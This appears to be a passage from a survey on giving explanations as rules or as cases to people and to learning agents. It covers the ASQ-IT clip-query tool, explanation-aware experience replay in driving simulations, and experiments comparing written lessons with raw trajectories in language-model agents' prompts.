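*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool that combines the two formats. Users describe the behaviour they want to see instead of waiting for a system to select revealing clips. Their queries resemble rules, and the answers are cases.

To search for clips of a simulated car on a highway, for example, a user fills in menus for how the clip should start and end, and for what should happen in between. The tool translates these choices into a formula about the order of events. A request for clips in which a condition c holds from the start until the end state becomes

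(start and c) and next (c until end)

If the start is "lane 1", the end is "lane 4" and c is "behind another car", the tool looks for clips in which the car moves from lane 1 to lane 4 while staying behind another car. It scans forward through a recording until it reaches the end of a matching clip, then scans backward to find its start. The user can watch the results and refine the query.

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. Forty people took part, and the analysis included 38. They answered six multiple-choice questions that involved matching queries with clips and written descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the questions, and accuracy on all six was above the 25% expected from guessing. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on what happened between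 the start and the end. Participants generally found the tool effective but were neutral about its efficiency.

The second study tested whether ASQ-IT helped people find a fault. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning investigated cars that changed their behaviour after a particular event. One car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to crash. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version of HIGHLIGHTS that favours varied clips.

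The students using ASQ-IT did better and could test their own ideas about the fault. One suspected that the car misbehaved when it was above another car, perhaps only in lane 2, and proposed searching for clips of that situation in lane 2 and then in other lanes. If the car also misbehaved in the other lanes, the lane would not matter. A fixed set of clips might not include both situations, since HIGHLIGHTS selects states for their importance, not their relevance to a particular hypothesis. With only 13 students, the size of ASQ-IT's advantage is uncertain.

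ASQ-IT can only find behaviour that someone has recorded, so an empty result does not prove that the agent would never act that way. Users can query only the conditions that an expert has put in the menus. In the first study, participants asked for the car's speed and its distance from other cars, but the highway menus lacked both, so they could not have used this version to find a car that brakes above 50.

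The fault in the second study was also unusually easy to describe. The researchers had created it by switching from one trained policy to another when two conditions held, so the correct answer was a short rule that the menus could express. A developer who knew the trigger could have fixed the agent by removing the switch. A fault that a single network has learned may not have such a simple trigger, and correcting it would usually require more training.

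## What happens when the explanation is given to the agent itself?

Rules and cases can change what an agent learns, but neither format is reliably better. Sorting a driving agent's past experiences by the traffic rule behind each reward helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Language-model agents sometimes do better with written lessons and sometimes with full records of past attempts. These experiments measured how well the agents performed, not whether people understood them.

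### Constraints as rules, demonstrations as cases

Sovrano and colleagues count safety constraints as rules for the agent and demonstrations as cases. A constraint can change what the agent optimises, for example by reducing its reward when it speeds, or limit what it can do, for example by disabling the accelerator above a speed of 50.

Both approaches have drawbacks. If the accelerator never works above 50, the car cannot learn that speeding has bad consequences, so it may speed as soon as someone removes the constraint. Demonstrations need an expert, and for some problems no expert exists.

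Engineers could also add the rules to the agent's input, but then a change in the regulations would change what the agent observes, and the agent might need a lot of retraining. Sovrano and colleagues instead propose changing which past experiences the agent learns from, without changing its input. They compare the agent to Luke Skywalker taking flying lessons from Chewbacca. Luke doesn't speak Chewbacca's language, but he can work out what each growl means from the situations in which he hears it.

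### Sorting experiences by rule

Many agents learn from a sample of their replay buffer. A common refinement, prioritised experience replay, samples experiences with a large error more often. The error is the gap between the agent's current estimate of an action's value and the estimate implied by the reward and the next state. It measures how surprising an experience was but does not identify which rule made it surprising. Some exceptions, such as a special limit for ambulances, may also be so rare that newer experiences replace every example of them in the buffer.

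Sovrano and colleagues' method, explanation-aware experience replay, works as follows:

1. A program called the explainer checks each experience against the rules and labels it with the rule behind its reward.
2. The buffer holds a separate cluster of experiences for each label. If several rules explain a reward, the experience goes into the smallest of their clusters.
3. Once the buffer is full, each new experience replaces the oldest one in the clusters that are above a minimum size.
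4. To train, the agent picks a cluster, favouring those with a high total error, and then picks an experience from it, again favouring large errors.

A collection of experiences in which the rule "no faster than 50" decided the reward thus stands in for the rule. The agent receives only these experiences, never the rule or the label.

The researchers also tried labels that need no knowledge of the rules. These record whether the agent was doing better or worse than its recent average. When they used both kinds of label, each rule had two clusters, one for better and one for worse performance.

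Replaying rare events often would distort the agent's estimates, because it would learn as if those events were common. The method therefore gives less weight to experiences that it is more likely to draw. If one experience is four times as likely to be drawn as the least likely one, its update counts a quarter as much.

### How large a cluster can grow

Two formulas set the minimum and maximum size of a cluster:

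S_min = N / (|C| × ξ)

S_max = S_min + (ξ − 1) × |C| × S_min

N is the size of the buffer, |C| is the number of clusters, and ξ is the size proportion, a number of at least 1 that the researchers choose. For a buffer of 12,000 experiences with 12 labels and a size proportion of 3, the minimum cluster size is 12,000/36, or about 333. The maximum is 333 + 2 × 12 × 333, or about 8,333, which is the space left when the other 11 clusters are at their minimum. With a size proportion of 1, every cluster holds 1,000 experiences.

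Changing the size proportion can reverse which kind of experience the agent practises more. Suppose the average error is 0.1 for experiences of ordinary driving and 0.5 for experiences of a rare exception. With a proportion of 3, the clusters might hold 8,333 and 333 experiences, so their total errors are about 833 and 167, and the agent practises ordinary driving five times as often. With a proportion of 1, the totals are 100 and 500, and it practises the exception five times as often.

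Sovrano and colleagues argue that an agent should learn common situations before exceptions, which favours a proportion above 1. But after trying several values, they used 1 for two of their three learning algorithms, DQN and TD3, and 3 for SAC.

### Results under easy, medium and hard rules

The researchers tested the method in two driving simulations. In the first, a car moves around a 15 × 15 grid, where each cell has its own type of road, and chooses a direction and a speed. The faster it enters a new cell, the more it earns, but if it breaks a speed limit, it loses 1 point and the drive ends. In the second, the car steers and accelerates continuously along a network of roads, called the graph, and must also stay on them. A reward has five possible explanations under the easy rules, 12 under the medium rules and 20 under the hard rules.

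The table gives median rewards for six of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm. "Ordinary" means prioritised replay without clusters. In the last column, the agent picks clusters at random instead of favouring those with a high total error.

| Task and algorithm | Ordinary | Performance labels | Rule labels | Both labels | Both, random clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy grid, DQN | 17.13 | 14.84 | 13.68 | 14.70 | 14.88 |
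| Medium grid, DQN | 7.99 | 7.59 | 8.06 | 11.62 | 9.21 |
| Hard grid, DQN | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.75 | 3.14 | 0.95 |
| Hard graph, TD3 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 20.65 | 14.54 | 10.31 |
| Hard graph, SAC | 26.85 | 22.92 | 32.14 | 32.58 | 17.85 |
| Hard graph, sparse rewards, SAC | 1.15 | 1.53 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.81 |

The clearest success is TD3 on the hard graph, where the agent learned to drive only in the versions with rule labels. On the medium and hard grids, the agent did best with both rule and performance labels. Rule labels alone made almost no difference on the medium grid and did not help on the hard one, where the reward was 1.75 compared with 1.99 for ordinary replay. Performance labels alone did not help on either grid.

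It is therefore unclear how much the meaning of the rules contributed. Using both labels also doubles the number of clusters, to as many as 40 under the hard rules, and smaller clusters could change the results whatever their labels mean. A comparison with arbitrary labels would have separated the two effects, but Sovrano and colleagues did not make one.

They expected the method to help most when the rules were complicated. This held on the grid, where every labelled version did worse than ordinary replay under the easy rules. But with SAC on the graph, rule labels helped less as the rules got harder, raising the reward by 111% under the easy rules, 71% under the medium rules and 20% under the hard ones.

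Sparse rewards caused another problem. With them, the car earned a point only when it reached a new junction, so most of its rewards were penalties. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that an agent with many clusters of penalties and few of successes may spend too much of its training on failures. This may be why SAC with both labels learned nothing useful on the hard graph with sparse rewards.

The percentages in the paper's text don't match its table. In the text, the best labelled version is 0.4% worse than ordinary replay on the easy grid, and both labels together are 57% better on the medium grid and 81% better on the hard one. The medians in the table give about 13%, 45% and 58%. The table also lists identical figures for ordinary TD3 on the easy and medium graphs, so one set is probably a copying error.

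Each median comes from the best 5% of a training run, and the published ranges cover variation only within that stretch. The ranges do not show how much the results would change if the researchers trained the agents again.

### Lessons and trajectories in a prompt

A language-model agent can use past experience without any change to its weights. Developers include text about earlier attempts in its prompt. The text might be a lesson, such as "recheck the field formats after a validation error", which works like a rule, or the full record of an earlier attempt, which is a case.

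The difference is partly one of degree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Compression Spectrum*, place memories, skills and rules on a single scale of increasing compression. Some systems use more than one point on this scale. ExpeL, for example, gives the model all its collected lessons along with the past trajectories most similar to the current task, according to *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026).

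The agent in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* mostly receives lessons, although the paper calls its method case-based. After each task, the system records background knowledge, warnings drawn from failures and procedures that worked, and arranges past cases from easy to difficult. The researchers tested it on six kinds of technical analysis, such as working out why a training run had become unstable. The system scored the maximum of 4.0 on all six, while the best alternative scored between 1.3 and 3.8, depending on the task.

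In a separate test on two tasks, an agent given a fixed set of general rules instead scored 2.9, while agents given any three of the four kinds of case knowledge scored 3.0 to 3.4. No agent received the raw trajectories, so the test compares general rules with lessons from relevant work. The lessons also came from the same six projects as the test tasks, so they may have reminded the agents of the points that earned marks.

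### Copying failed attempts

Giving a model a raw record can lead it to repeat what is in the record, including mistakes. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, gave a 9-billion-parameter model ten of its own earlier attempts at a programming problem. Each attempt's score was the share of tests it passed. They then had the model write 500 new programs under each condition and counted how many had the same structure as an earlier attempt.

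| What the model saw with the problem | Matched any attempt | Matched the worst | Matched the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 16.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts without scores | 34.3% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts with their scores | 30.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Ten attempts, all scored 0 | about 27% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Ten attempts and an instruction not to copy them | about 30% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
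| A written summary of what went wrong | about 12% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

When the model saw the attempts, the share of its programs that matched one of them roughly doubled, from 16.3% to 34.3%. The scores had the expected effect, but it was small. Even with its low score shown, the worst attempt was more than three times as likely to reappear as when the model saw no attempts. The order mattered more than the score. When the researchers moved the best attempt to the end of the list, the share of programs that matched it rose from 3.0% to 13.2%.

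In *D'BEAST*, by contrast, the simulated car learned to avoid repeating failures by training on them. A failed program in a prompt does not change the model's weights, and the model may imitate it.

Written summaries avoided the copying, which is an advantage of lessons over cases. But repeating an earlier program can be the right choice if it works. The copying test covered only one fairly small model and two sets of programming problems, and larger models may make better use of the scores.

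### When raw trajectories beat lessons

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) directly compared lessons with the trajectories behind them. In the main test, GPT-5.4 solved puzzles about working out how one coloured grid turns into another. It received correct solutions to earlier puzzles and had to update its lessons after each one. The table shows its accuracy after 400 updates.

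| How the model stored its experience | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but did not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw trajectories | 76.6% |

Most of the damage came from repeated updating. Each time the model rewrote a lesson, it could lose a detail or add a mistake, and the next version built on that mistake. Another test used 19 puzzles that the model could solve without any memory. Its accuracy fell to 52.6% after ten rounds of updating its lessons one puzzle at a time, even though it had the correct solutions. When it wrote lessons from all 19 puzzles together, it still solved them all.

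Some of the model's lessons combined puzzles that needed different methods, some left out the conditions under which they applied, and some were too narrow because they came from a series of similar puzzles. In a shopping simulation, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and the agent's success rate rose when the researchers deleted that procedure. Such a mistake would probably be harder to trace in a large collection of raw trajectories.

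In other tasks, written lessons sometimes helped agents more than raw trajectories did. When Claude Haiku 4.5 operated simulated phone and computer apps, it succeeded 68% of the time without memory, 66% with all the raw trajectories and 74% with the best lessons. But on household tasks in a text-based simulation, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 90% with all the raw trajectories and 58% to 85% with four versions of written lessons.

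One possible improvement is to store each lesson with the case it came from. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), a language model reviews each successful run and writes down when a lesson applies and when it does not. It also records the agent's key decisions and the later events that showed each one was necessary. This could keep lessons from being stored without their conditions, and it lets a developer check them against what happened in the run.

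### When lessons beat raw trajectories

In *Reusing Past Repairs Through Hierarchical Trajectory Abstraction for Coding Agents*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that raw trajectories were less useful for repairing software. Their system, STAIR, summarises records of successful repairs at several levels of generality. In one example, an agent removed an "Add" button, found that users could still add items and traced the problem to a hidden shortcut. A more general lesson is to check that the server also rejects a blocked action, and the most general is to enforce a restriction at every layer of a system.

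For a new problem, STAIR retrieves relevant summaries from several levels and adapts them into a plan. The researchers compared this with other ways of using past repairs on 125 real software problems:

| What the agent received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Raw trajectories | 57.6% |
| Only the most general lessons | 58.4% |
| Only medium-level lessons | 60.8% |
| Only the most specific lessons | 64.0% |
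| Lessons from several levels | 80.0% |

The agent solved only one more problem with the most general lessons than with the raw trajectories, and eight more with the most specific lessons. Most of the advantage came from combining specific and general lessons. The comparison did not include an agent without past repairs, so it does not show whether the raw trajectories helped.

Differences between the two tasks may explain much of the disagreement between these results and those of Zhang, Lin and colleagues. The puzzles came from a few families, and each record was a problem with its correct solution, so an old solution could be a close model for a new one. A software repair log contains failed attempts, tool output and file names that may be irrelevant to the next problem. STAIR also writes its summaries once, in advance, which avoids the repeated rewriting that degraded the puzzle lessons.

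Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, combined lessons with trajectories. Their system, TQG-Exp, gives each attempt a loss:

loss = (1 − y) + (1 − quality)

Here y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Quality is at most 1 and falls if the attempt is unusually long, contains invalid or repeated actions, or goes wrong early. A success with a quality of 0.6 has a loss of 0.4, and a failure of the same quality has a loss of 1.4. The system tries each task with and without the retrieved lessons and credits the lessons with the reduction in loss. This resembles the tests that remove training experiences, but it requires only another attempt, not retraining.

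On the household tasks, an agent with both lessons and trajectories succeeded 96.2% of the time in the "seen" set and 90.8% in the "unseen" set. Removing the trajectories lowered these rates to 91.4% and 89.8%. A second model's success rate also fell more on the seen tasks than on the unseen ones. This suggests that cases help most when the new task closely resembles an old one, while lessons carry over better to unfamiliar tasks.

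The researchers did not test TQG-Exp with trajectories alone. The nearest comparison is MemRL, a rival system that stores complete trajectories and succeeded 90.0% and 90.3% of the time. On the seen tasks, MemRL used about 114,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per attempt, compared with 38,000 for TQG-Exp. Raw cases can therefore require many more tokens than lessons, even where they work about as well.

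### One list for an agent and a person

The fact that an explanation helps an agent learn is not evidence that it would help a person understand. Kwon and colleagues' model did about as well with earlier programs whose middle lines had been shuffled (an average score of 0.243) as with intact ones (0.245). A person would need the lines in their original order to learn how the program worked. Similarly, the labels in explanation-aware replay could still help the agent if they were meaningless codes, as long as they sorted the experiences in the same way.

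*Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022) proposes using the same cases both to explain an agent's behavior and to guide a new agent. The original agent combines a neural network with a small memory of states that the network evaluates poorly. After training, the agent performs the task once more, and the system records a short, ordered list of the remembered states it relies on and the action it takes in each. A new agent can use this list by taking the recorded action whenever its current state is close enough to one in the list.

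Blakeman and Mareschal found that these lists helped new agents learn faster. They judged their value to people only by inspecting the lists, and concluded that the lists contained the essential decisions for crossing two small grid worlds.

A person might use such a list differently from an agent. In one task, a car has to gain momentum by reversing before it can climb a hill. One list included a single backward action, which was enough because the car had started relatively close to the goal. An agent would take that action only in a similar state, but a person who saw the list might expect one backward action to work from anywhere in the valley.
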